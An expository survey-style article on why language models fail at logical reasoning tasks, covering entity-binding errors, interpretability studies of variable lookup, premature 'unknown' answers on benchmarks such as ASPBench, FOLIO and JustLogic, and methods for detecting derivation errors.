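Chen and colleagues' diagnosis of path confusion is doubtful in one case. The question was who leads the country that circulates the Korean yen. The graph lists North Korea as a country that formerly used this currency and the Empire of Japan as a country that used it. The model chose the Empire of Japan, found no leader listed, and replied that the answer was not specified. The answer key gives Kim Jong-un. Neither country circulates the Korean yen today, and the model's choice is at least as defensible as the key's choice of North Korea.

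The new question generated from this case is worse because its answer key is wrong. In its facts, country B uses currency X, while country A formerly used X and now uses Y. The question is who leads the country that circulates X, but the key gives the leader of country A. A model that correctly chose the leader of country B would be marked wrong. Human reviewers nevertheless rated all the graph questions they sampled as unambiguous.

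Faulty answer keys might help explain why stronger models gain so little on the new graph questions that test reasoning. The small Llama 3.1 8B got 44% on these questions and the best model got 55%, while the same ten models ranged from 42% to 81% on the questions about tables. If reasoning ability were the only limit, one would expect stronger models to pull further ahead on graphs too.

Models also choose wrong individuals outside logic tests. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that act through tools such as a calendar or an email program. No model chose the wrong tool, but models from every family tested sometimes used the right tool on the wrong thing, which amounts to applying the right predicate to the wrong individual. For example, they emailed the wrong Alex, or moved an internal meeting about a launch instead of the launch itself. Some tasks were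 ambiguous, such as deleting an old launch plan when there were several, and the model should have asked which one was meant. A Prolog program that tries Eve can go back and try Bob, but an agent can't undo sending an email.

### Renaming names and reversing relations

Zhou and colleagues ran a more controlled test, renaming either an individual or a predicate throughout each of 400 problems. On average, the six models changed their answer on 33% of the problems, ranging from 28% for o4-mini to 37% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32%. Changes to the premises, such as reordering them or repeating one, altered the answer only 16% of the time. That is a rough baseline for how often a harmless edit changes the answer, and renaming about doubled it.

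In one case, the language model correctly answered "true" to a problem about a text summarization model trained with machine learning algorithms. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the meaningful predicates with abstract symbols, it answered "unknown", although the same derivation still worked. Familiar words had evidently helped it reach the answer, but this doesn't show that it gave a variable the wrong value. The 33% figure combines renamed individuals with renamed predicates, so it can't be used to tell which matters more.

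*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests reversed arguments more directly, using problems that describe an order through a chain of comparisons. It rewrites some of the comparisons with the inverse relation, so that "Ann is before Bob" becomes "Bob is after Ann". The meaning is the same, but a model that overlooks the change of relation will put the two names in the wrong order.

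Accuracy depended on which comparisons the researchers rewrote. In one version they rewrote the last ones in the chain, and in the other they rewrote the same number at random positions. Accuracy was lower with scattered rewriting in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary. The largest drop was GPT-5's, from 90.5% to 82.8% on problems with "before" and "after". Both figures are for rewritten problems, so they don't measure the effect of reversal itself. With scattered rewriting, the wording no longer shows where in the chain a comparison belongs, and the model has to switch direction repeatedly. Either could explain the drop.

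Researchers had reported this weakness by 2023. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists relations and their converses among the known problems and cites work from 2023. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reported that language models did not recognize when Python code had swapped two names, and that larger models did worse. Large models have seen common names used in their usual sense many times, which probably makes it harder for them to follow a new definition in the prompt.

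One proposed remedy changes how a network represents names. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol (2024) claim that language models do not represent symbols as distinct but interchangeable, as the variables of a rule are. Normally a network learns a separate list of numbers for each symbol, so each symbol can pick up its own associations. In their design, interchangeable symbols share one part of the list, and the other part is random. The network can then tell X from Y but can't learn anything specific to X. This worked better than training on many renamed copies of each problem when the network was tested on symbols it had never seen, in tasks such as finding truth values that satisfy a formula.

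### How a transformer learns to look up a value

A logic engine keeps a table of which variable has which value. A transformer has no such table built in, so researchers have asked whether it can learn to do the same job. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one from scratch on short programs like this:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
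z = q
#z:
```

The last line asks for the value of z. The model has to go from z to q, from q to b and from b to 8, and ignore k. The real programs had 16 assignments and a query, chains of one to four links, and other chains that served as distractors. The network had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it trained on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy rose in jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
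|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | followed the chain |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked because Wu and colleagues favoured long chains when they generated the programs. A long chain has to start early, so the answer was often near the top. When it was on the first line, the network was right more than 90% of the time. ASPBench may allow a similar shortcut, because one set of names fits the variables in its printed programs so well.

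To see how the trained network found its answers, Wu and colleagues ran it on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. They copied the network's internal state at one place from the second run into the first. If the answer switched to the new number, that place was carrying the value. The number moved from line to line along the chain, roughly one link per layer from the sixth to the ninth. In the tenth layer, the network matched the result to the variable in the query. The same attention head (one of several units in a layer that copy information between tokens) took part in both the second and the third link, which suggests a general lookup procedure rather than a separate one for each length of chain.

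Variable names and numbers also occupied separate parts of the internal state. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as predicted 92% of the time, and swapping only the part for names did so 87% of the time.

The network kept the shortcut when it learned to follow chains. For programs with the answer on the first line, it still moved the number straight to the end within the first two layers. It used the lookup procedure only where the shortcut would have failed. A network can therefore reach near-perfect accuracy using two methods, and testing it only on programs with the answer on the first line would not distinguish them.

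The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to look up values reliably, though on a task with no joins. Each variable in a chain leads to the next, so the network never has to find a value that satisfies two conditions at once. The network also trained on hundreds of thousands of programs of a single type, unlike large language models.

### How large models link names to facts

Large models face the same problem whenever a prompt lists who goes with what. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They also copied internal states between runs, using pairs of texts such as these:

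| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 1st pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2nd pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3rd pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4th pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

On text A the model answers "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues then replaced its state at the last token of the question with the state from text B. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

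- If it contains a position, namely the second pair, the answer is "jam".
- If it contains the name Ann, the answer is "ale", which goes with Ann in text A.
- If it contains a direct pointer to the word "pie", the answer is "pie".

Models used position, the name and the pointer to select a group. When the list had 20 pairs or groups, they relied almost entirely on position for the first and last groups. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, as if position located the group only roughly. The name and the pointer identified a single group much more precisely.

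The researchers summarized this in a formula for the score that the model gives to the item in group i:

```
score(i) = w_pos · bell(i; P, σ) + w_name · [i = N] + w_pointer · [i = R]
```

P, N and R are the groups indicated by the position, the name and the pointer. The square brackets equal 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights. The bell curve is centred on P, and its width σ is greatest for groups in the middle of the list. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula's predictions for one small Gemma model scored 0.95. A formula based only on an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all groups as equally likely, which scored 0.50.

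A blurred position alone doesn't cause a wrong answer, because in an ordinary run all three signals indicate the same group. The risk of error grows when the other signals weaken too. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted more filler text between the groups, the name had less influence and the position became blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the small Gemma model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

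In these experiments, every name occurred in only one group, whereas a logic program can repeat a name across many facts. Most facts in the coptic_church program mention Scott, so "the fact with Scott in it" doesn't identify a single fact, and a model also needs the predicate and the argument's place. If the findings carry over, the wrong individuals a model chooses should come disproportionately from neighbouring facts and from facts that share a name with the right one. Experimenters could check this by shuffling the facts and recording which individual replaces the right one.

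A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model had lost track of the right one. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested 16 small open models, with at most 14 billion parameters each. Each prompt contained a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a request for the word paired with one of the nouns. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 97.9% of the time, so even a model of that size can nearly always do a single lookup in a short list.

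For the 14 models that made enough mistakes, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct word from the model's internal state. On questions the model had answered wrongly, the classifier was right about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight words at random. So in some of the failures, the correct link was present but the model did not use it. The classifier's accuracy ranged from no better than chance in the weakest models to 65% in one with 1.3 billion parameters.

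Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the internal state towards the word the classifier had read, without supplying the right answer. In a variant of the task with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. It also turned 3% to 36% of correct answers into wrong ones, because the classifier sometimes misread a link that the model had used correctly.

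## Answering "unknown" too early

When a model skips a subgoal or uses the wrong individual, it often answers "unknown", as happened with both errors on the coptic_church program. That answer is justified only after a complete search, which takes far more work than a proof.

### What it takes to establish "unknown"

Suppose we add to the family program the rule that nobody is an ancestor of their own ancestor. Two rule applications prove `ancestor(ann, cal)`, and anyone can check them without looking at the rest of the program. But showing that `ancestor(ann, ann)` is unknown requires running forward chaining to the end. It finishes with eight statements: two about parents, three about ancestors and three with a minus sign. A checker must then confirm that none of the 45 instances of the rules for the three individuals adds a ninth.

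The gap widens as programs grow. If we add seven more people, the proof of `ancestor(ann, cal)` still has two steps, but the number of instances to rule out rises from 45 to 1,200. In full first-order logic, which also allows statements such as "everyone has a parent", the search may never end. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always detect when no derivation exists.

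Kazemi and colleagues encountered this problem in practice when they tested PaLM. A worked example can show the model a proof that a statement is true or false, but they point out that no natural chain of thought leads to "unknown". Their forward-working baseline, Selection-Inference, too often chose the label closest to "not proved". That label was "unknown" when it was available, and "disproved" when the only possible answers were "proved" and "disproved".

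A model's "unknown" can come about in three ways:

- The query is undetermined, as `ancestor(ann, ann)` is, and the answer is right.
- The search is unfinished. Asked about `ancestor(cal, ann)`, a model may notice that Cal has no children and stop there, without looking for the derivation of `-ancestor(cal, ann)` that makes the answer "false".
- The model abstains. It has derived `-ancestor(cal, ann)`, or has good grounds for "false", but gives "unknown" as the safer reply.

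The answer looks the same each time. It is premature after an unfinished search or an abstention.

### Caution or missed derivations?

In ASPBench's entailment task, "unknown" is the right answer to 26.6% of the queries, but the 14 models gave it 47.2% of the time on average. They rarely answered "true" when the answer was "false", or the reverse. Ren and colleagues call this a risk-averse bias, meaning that models tend to answer "unknown" when a "true" or "false" might be wrong.

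A model without any such preference could produce the same figures. Imagine a searcher that never takes an invalid step, answers "unknown" whenever it finds no derivation, and misses a share m of the derivations that exist. It answers "unknown" to every undetermined query and to a share m of the settled ones:

```
26.6% + m × 73.4% = 47.2%
m = 20.6 / 73.4 = 28%
```

Missing 28% of the existing derivations is therefore enough to match the average. This searcher also never confuses "true" with "false", because that would require deriving the opposite statement, so the rarity of such errors is not evidence of caution. ASPBench's prompt could also contribute. It tells the model to apply the rules and then compare the query with the conclusions it has derived, so a model that derived too little would be following the instructions when it answered "unknown".

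The calculation assumes that the searcher makes no other kind of error. If it wrongly answered "true" or "false" to 10% of the undetermined queries, it would need to miss about 32% of the derivations to reach the same total. Many ASPBench programs contain default negation, where missing a derivation of p makes `not p` appear to hold. A searcher that misses derivations could draw incorrect conclusions as well as answer "unknown".

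The models also differ widely around this average. o3-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.96, so they can't have given many extra "unknown" answers. If these three gave that answer about 27% of the time, the other 11 must have averaged about 53%.

Four experiments could help separate caution from missed derivations. Each uses settled queries to which a model has answered "unknown":

| Experiment | Result if the model was cautious | Result if it missed the derivation |
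|---|---|---|
| Ask again without the "unknown" option | mostly right answers | about half right, by guessing |
| Ask for the derivation too | a complete derivation, then "unknown" | a derivation that breaks off |
| Allow a longer chain of thought | little change | fewer "unknown" answers |
| Tell the model that wrong answers cost nothing | more right answers | more guesses, about half of them right |

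Ren and colleagues did not run these experiments. They did find that, among models of similar size, longer chains of thought went with higher scores. This fits missed derivations better as an explanation, since more text gives a model more room to search. Studies on other test sets come closer to testing this directly.

### Asking about the negation as well

FOLIO is a collection of short stories that people wrote and paired with first-order logic formulas. Each story comes with conclusions that are true, false or undetermined given the story. In *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave two models the formulas for 204 conclusions, 135 of which are true or false given the story. The models had to reply with only a label, without a chain of thought. GPT-5.2 answered "unknown" to 41.5% of those 135, and Claude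 Sonnet 4.5 to 72.6%.

The instructions told the models not to use "unknown" to express doubt about their own reasoning. If deliberate hedging caused most of these answers, that instruction should have prevented many of them. Stronger pressure in early versions of the prompt did not reliably reduce "unknown" answers, and it sometimes added errors on undetermined queries. Missed derivations are a plausible cause, because a model that can write only a label cannot search for a derivation in writing.

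Huang and colleagues then tried to recover the missing answers by asking about the negation of each conclusion. Call the conclusion H. If H is true, its negation is false, and if H is undetermined, so is its negation. A program uses this relation as follows:

1. It asks the model for a label for H and, in a separate call, a label for the negation of H.
2. If one answer is "true" and the other "false", it accepts them.
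3. If either answer is "unknown", it asks that question again. To keep the answer "unknown", the model must name the premise that is missing.
4. If only one of the two questions now has a definite answer, the program works out the other. If the negation is true, for example, H is false.
5. If both answers are still "unknown", it asks two yes-or-no questions: whether the story entails H, and whether it entails the negation. If exactly one answer is "yes", that decides the label. Otherwise "unknown" stands.
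6. If the answers are definite but contradict each other, as when both are "true", it asks the model to choose a consistent pair.

This took 4.4 calls per conclusion for GPT-5.2 and 4.9 for Claude, on average. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report translate into these counts:

| | Settled: right | Settled: "unknown" | Settled: opposite answer | Undetermined: right | Undetermined: "true" or "false" |
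|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one call | 69 | 56 | 10 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2, with the method | 78 | 49 | 8 | 61 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, one call | 30 | 98 | 7 | 56 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the method | 52 | 72 | 11 | 48 | 21 |

Overall accuracy rose from 63.7% to 68.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 42.2% to 49.0% for Claude. GPT-5.2 lost no accuracy on undetermined queries, but Claude did. The method changed 34 of Claude's answers, all from "unknown" to "true" or "false". Eight of those queries were undetermined, so the new answers were wrong. The other 26 queries did have a true or false answer, and Claude got 22 of them right, compared with about 13 expected from guessing.

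Claude could therefore find many of the answers it had not given. It could have been too cautious at first, or it could have missed derivations, since each extra call gives the model another chance to find one. A fair comparison would have asked the original question four or five times and taken the most common answer, which Huang and colleagues name as a next step. They found that extra calls alone are not enough. An early version with three calls and no yes-or-no questions left GPT-5.2's accuracy at 63.2% on 500 training examples and slightly raised its share of "unknown" answers.

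Even with the method, Claude answered "unknown" to more than half of the settled queries. These rates describe replies without written reasoning, however.

### "Uncertain" answers in JustLogic

In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let models write a chain of thought and reported accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "true", "false" or "uncertain". "Uncertain" was correct for 34.9% of the 1,050 test questions. The problems use propositional logic, which has no variables, so a model cannot choose the wrong individual. A typical paragraph states that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that in either case fertilizers contain phosphorus. It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus.

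The table covers the six models that answered all of them. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracy for each label and the share of "uncertain" answers.

| Model | "Uncertain" answers | Settled, answered "uncertain" | Settled, otherwise wrong | Undetermined, answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | 15% | under 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 19% | 5% | 6% |
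| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 35% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.3% | 35% | 18% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.0% | 17% | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.7% | 53% | 18% | 6% |

GPT-5.5, the newest model, comes close to the imagined searcher that never takes an invalid step but misses derivations. It got about 100 of the 683 settled questions wrong, nearly always by answering "uncertain". Llama 3 8B answered "uncertain" almost exactly as often as it should have, but often to the wrong questions. A comparison of totals, like the one for ASPBench, can therefore miss many errors.

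In some of its answers, OpenAI's o1 seems to have given up searching for a proof. It answered only 70 questions, ten for each proof size (the total number of inference steps) from 1 to 7. At size 7, it answered "uncertain" to nine of the ten. It often wrote less on problems of sizes 5 to 7 than on those of sizes 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues also noticed that models tended to conclude too early when choosing their reasoning one step at a time, and told the models to keep exploring before they answered.

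Misreading a premise can also prevent a derivation. One problem said that some people "mistakenly believe" that most roses grow fairly rapidly. This implies that most roses do not grow that way, but GPT-4o replied that the sentence only mentions a belief and so gives no information about the roses. GPT-4o may have searched completely but started from the wrong premises.

The way Chen and colleagues built the questions makes the results harder to interpret. The query for a "true" or "false" question is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so the same statement always appears in the paragraph. For an "uncertain" question, the generator picks a sentence on the same topic that the argument doesn't use. A simple program can therefore answer "uncertain" if the query's statement is missing from the paragraph, and otherwise choose between "true" and "false" from the wording. It gets 79.6% right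 without any reasoning, a higher score than seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested.

This shortcut is only partly sound logic. If consistent premises never mention a simple statement, they cannot prove or disprove it, so "uncertain" is the right answer. But the premises settle every statement they do mention only because of how the generator works. A model can answer "uncertain" correctly on this test without ruling out many derivations, so the low error rates in the last column are probably too favourable. The premature "uncertain" answers are more informative, because models gave them even though the premises mentioned the statement, which was a clue that the query was settled.

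Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 64.6% overall to 49.1% on the questions that the program gets wrong, while GPT-5.5's fell only from 88.8% to 83.2%. People did slightly better on these questions than overall, which suggests that they did not use the shortcut, though only 18 people took part and each answered seven questions.

### Offering and withdrawing the "unknown" option

The most direct way to test for caution is to remove the "unknown" option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three smaller commercial models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They used 500 questions from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, an artificial test set whose derivations have 1 to 20 steps. The correct answer was always "true" or "false". The models first answered with only those two options, and then with "unknown" as a third.

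Adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues conclude that much of this abstention is a reaction to the extra option rather than real uncertainty. But accuracy should fall anyway if a model was guessing and now has a better way to report that it found nothing. Suppose it derives the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. With two options, it gets k + (1 − k)/2 right. If it replaces every guess with "unknown", only k remains:

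| Model and test set | Right with two options | Expected if guesses become "unknown" | Right with three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 68.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 76.0% | 79.2% |

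The expected drop averages 20.7 points, close to the 19.8 that Ling and colleagues measured, so the measured drop can't show that the models answered "unknown" to questions they could have answered correctly.

The rerun by Ling and colleagues is better evidence. They took the questions a model had answered "unknown" and asked them again, allowing only "true" or "false". The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. If the models knew a share a of the answers and guessed the rest, then a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66, so a = 32%. So in perhaps a third of these cases the model said "unknown" when it could give the answer, and in about two thirds it seems to have missed the derivation.

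Ling and colleagues call the 32% a lower bound. It could also be too high, because a model may beat chance by picking up on wording without having a derivation, as the JustLogic program does. The share ranged from 5% for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD to 67% for the most favourable combination of model and test set. The models' reasoning before "unknown" answers did not reliably contain the right answer either. A separate language model judged that 40.6% of these reasoning texts pointed to the right answer and 37.4% to the opposite one, a difference that could be due to chance.

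Some of the other experiments fit both explanations. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. One wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The models may have been imitating abstention, as Ling and colleagues argue, or they may have failed to find a derivation and chosen the only label left for that outcome. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps. They chose "unknown" again in all three repeated runs for 66% of the questions where they had abstained. Ling and colleagues take this as a sign of a stable bias, but the models could also have abstained repeatedly because the same problems were too hard for them in every run.

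Ordinary multiple-choice tests give the clearest sign that convention matters. With four options, GPT-5.4-nano answered only about half of the questions correctly on LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, so it must often have been unsure. But when Ling and colleagues added "unknown" as an option, the model chose it for only 5.6% of the questions. A model that always reported a failed search would have chosen it more often. People who write multiple-choice questions usually make one of the answers right, and the models may have learned this pattern.

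Training also affects this tendency. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller models chose "unknown" more often after being trained to follow instructions, though the training also made them more accurate. The difference nearly disappeared in the two largest models, which have 26 and 31 billion parameters.

When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their explanation in at least 94.6% of cases was that the question was objectively unanswerable, not that they were unable to answer it. Every question had a definite answer, but the models treated their failure to find a derivation as evidence that none existed.

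### Unwarranted "true" and "false"

Models also give definite answers to undetermined queries. In the one-call FOLIO test, GPT-5.2 did this for 8 of 69 undetermined queries and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 13. The three models in the study by Ling and colleagues did this about 15% of the time on 600 undetermined questions. These rates are lower than the rates of premature "unknown" in the same tests, but they depend heavily on how a test creates its undetermined queries.

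JustLogic uses unrelated statements, which are easy to recognise. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) includes undetermined queries that look almost like provable ones. In one problem, a frog has 81 dollars, a lion has 48 and a dog has 3. If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's fields. Under a higher-priority rule, anyone who attacks those fields does not build there, but nothing shows that the frog attacks them, so it builds the power plant.

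The generator makes such a problem undetermined through small changes, until a solver can no longer prove or disprove the query. It might cut the frog's money to 50 dollars, one dollar less than the lion and the dog have together. The rest of the derivation stays in place, so a model that overlooks the new amount will probably answer "proved". A model that answers "unknown" too early would get this question right and the original one wrong.

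Kazemi and colleagues divided the questions equally among the three possible answers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 33%. The models they fine-tuned or prompt-tuned, including Google's T5 and PaLM, did reasonably well on one-step problems but much worse on problems with two or three steps. Models that saw only a few worked examples did poorly at every depth. On deeper problems, a model has more chances to miss a derivation or to overlook a changed detail that breaks one, so a drop in accuracy could come from either mistake.

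Knowledge of the world can also lead models to answer "true" or "false" when the premises don't settle the question. One FOLIO conclusion states that the Picuris Mountains are in Texas, which the story neither supports nor rules out. GPT-5.2 answered "false" in a single call. The real mountains are in New Mexico, so it may have answered from memory. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 40.0% of FOLIO questions right without seeing the stories, while guessing would give 33.3%. Invented predicates make answering from memory less likely, which may be one reason definite errors are rare on ASPBench.

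Questions that leave out necessary information test for this error directly. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and others, collects questions that models should decline to answer, some because the context is underspecified. Ling and colleagues cite its finding that fine-tuning reduced models' abstention performance by 24%, but in their own experiments, training made small Gemma models answer "unknown" more often. Training can therefore make a model answer "unknown" more or less often, depending on what it rewards.

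The rules of a program also affect which wrong answer a model gives. With plain facts and rules, a missed derivation can only remove conclusions, so the usual result is "unknown". Default negation can turn the same mistake into an unwarranted "true". In the family example, Bob is Cal's parent. A model that misses the derivation of `has_child(bob)` will answer "unknown" when asked whether Bob has a child. If asked whether Bob is childless, it will apply the `childless` rule and answer "true", because `not has_child(bob)` appears to hold. BoardgameQA requires a similar step when the rule that supports the answer has a lower priority than a rule against it. The model then has to show that the rival rule does not apply by ruling out every derivation of at least one of its conditions. Kazemi and colleagues found that models did slightly better when most conflicts gave priority to the supporting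 rule and so did not require this step.

ASPBench could show how much default negation matters. About 10% of its entailment programs contain no negation, so a missed derivation can't lead to an unwarranted "true" in them. If missed derivations are the main problem, definite errors should occur mostly in the programs with default negation, especially where the wrong answer depends on a "not" condition that only a longer derivation would refute.

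## How derivation errors are detected and counted

A count of errors depends on how closely someone looks at each answer. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, print a ProofWriter problem that makes a good test case. Bob is big, cold, furry and smart, smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. The only rule that makes anyone white is about Gary, so the answer is "unknown". Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, correctly derived that Bob is green. It then assumed that a person has only one colour and answered "false". The methods below run from the loosest to the strictest, and each would reveal something different about this answer:

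| Method | What it would show about Bob | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the final answer with a key | the answer is wrong | faulty steps behind a right answer, and the cause of a wrong one |
| Have a person or a model read the chain of thought | the one-colour assumption | whatever the reader overlooks or misjudges |
| Translate each sentence and run a theorem prover on it | "Bob is not white" does not follow from the premises | mistakes in the translation, and leaps to true statements |
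| Have the model write a formal proof and check it by program | no premise or rule supports the last step | misreadings of English, if the problem is already in symbols |

### What final answers hide

Most studies compare final answers with an answer key, which is easy and requires little judgment. But a right answer can come from a faulty derivation, as PaLM's often did on ProofWriter, or from a clue in the wording, like the one that lets a simple program do well on JustLogic.

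The answer key can also be wrong. One puzzle printed by Wang and colleagues asks which of five vehicles is the second-oldest. The tractor is the second-newest, the limousine is newer than the hatchback but older than the sedan, and the minivan is newer than the sedan. From oldest to newest, the order must be hatchback, limousine, sedan, tractor, minivan, so the correct answer is the limousine, but the printed key gives the hatchback. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed the order of the limousine and the sedan when reading the clue and also chose the hatchback, so comparing its answer with the key counts it as correct despite the misreading.

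Accuracy is more informative when a study reports it separately for each correct label. Wang and colleagues generated stories from logical skeletons, with derivations of up to 17 steps, and asked whether a statement was true, false or undetermined. On the longest problems (14 to 17 steps), the model answered 178 of 300 correctly using a chain of thought. Calculated from the reported percentages, it was right on 41 of 96 true statements, 25 of 85 false ones and 112 of 119 undetermined ones. So 115 of the 122 errors were on statements that the premises prove or disprove. Most of these were probably premature "unknown" answers, since the model rarely gave a definite answer when the statement was undetermined, but accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

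### Judges who read the chain of thought

Wang and colleagues had four language models read 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers to these problems and classify the cause of each error. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and GPT-5's reasoning, and chose one category. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 had two votes each, and two smaller models had one each.

| Category | 1–2 steps | 6–9 steps | 14–17 steps |
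|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 53% | 17.5% | 5% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 80% | 82.5% |
| Empty or incoherent text | 0% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Errors judged | 15 | 40 | 40 |

At least three of the four judges agreed on 148 of the 169 answers. This agreement is only partly reassuring because the middle category is so broad, covering misread premises, invalid inferences, contradictions and wrong answers after correct steps. No category covers searches that stopped too soon, which were probably common, judging by the accuracy figures. When GPT-5 wrote no reasoning, as in one problem about a baker called Mason, the judges had no steps to check.

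A better way to test judges is to give them proofs whose errors are already known. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) test 24 models released since late 2024 on ProofGrid, their set of 15 tasks. In one task, the model reads 300 formal proofs, 53 of which contain a deliberate error, and has to find the first wrong line. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the error in 91% of the proofs that had one, Claude Opus 4.5 in 75%, GPT-5.2 in 64% and GPT-4o in 2%.

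False alarms were more common than missed errors. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, so it would greatly overcount derivation errors. Even GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs. Overall accuracy can also be misleading, because a judge that approves every proof is right 82% of the time on this set but detects no errors.

### A theorem prover for every sentence

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, replaced the judge with a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a given formula. Their system, MATP, works as follows:

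1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and every sentence of a model's reasoning into first-order logic.
2. The prover, called Vampire, tries to derive each sentence from the premises, and then its negation. The sentence is "true" if the first attempt succeeds, "false" if the second does, and "unknown" if neither does.
3. A program collects the true sentences, skipping any that follow from those it already has. It then tests whether the collection alone settles the conclusion.

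The results sort each response into one of six classes:

| Class | Final answer | Every sentence true? | Do the true sentences settle the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | right | yes | yes |
| T2 | right | no | yes |
| T3 | right | yes | no |
| T4 | right | no | no |
| F1 | wrong | yes | not considered |
| F2 | wrong | no | not considered |

Zheng and colleagues applied this to 10,830 responses from ten models to 1,083 problems from PrOntoQA-OOD (a successor to PrOntoQA), ProofWriter and FOLIO. Reasoning models and general models got similar numbers of the simple problems right, but their derivations differed. On PrOntoQA-OOD, more than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses were in class T1. Llama 3.1 8B often gave the right answer without a valid proof. In one F1 response, GPT-4o correctly derived in six lines that Bob is white but then chose the wrong answer, which would look like a missed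 derivation if only wrong answers were counted.

Three people labelled the steps in 600 responses by hand. MATP's macro-F1 against their labels was 94% on PrOntoQA-OOD, 91% on ProofWriter and 84% on FOLIO, while GPT-4o as a judge scored 48%, 49% and 45%. GPT-4o's scores probably understate how well it judged the steps, because macro-F1 gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. Suppose 140 steps are all correct, and a judge labels 139 of them "true" and one "unknown". Its F1 is 99.6% for "true" and 0 for "unknown", so its macro-F1 is 49.8%. GPT-4o scored exactly 49.8% when judging DeepSeek-R1's PrOntoQA-OOD responses, and seven of the 20 scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as judges on that test set are between 49.3% and 49.9%.

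In a second, fairer comparison, Zheng and colleagues altered correct chains from PrOntoQA-OOD to make 50 examples of each of the classes T1 to T4. MATP classified 99% of the 200 correctly, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 81% for GPT-4o, so the prover's lead was much smaller than in the first experiment.

MATP has a weakness that affects omitted steps in particular. It tests each sentence against the premises rather than against the sentences before it. Take the query `ancestor(ann, cal)` and two responses that both answer "true":

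- "Ann is an ancestor of Cal." This sentence follows from the premises, and it settles the conclusion by itself. By the procedure above the response belongs in T1, though it contains no derivation.
- "Ann is a parent of Bob. Bob is a parent of Cal. Bob is an ancestor of Cal." All three sentences are true, but they don't settle the query without the recursive rule, which the response leaves unstated. It belongs in T3.

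The second response derives more of its answer but gets the worse label. T1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a model derived its answer, and T3 can result from ordinary brevity.

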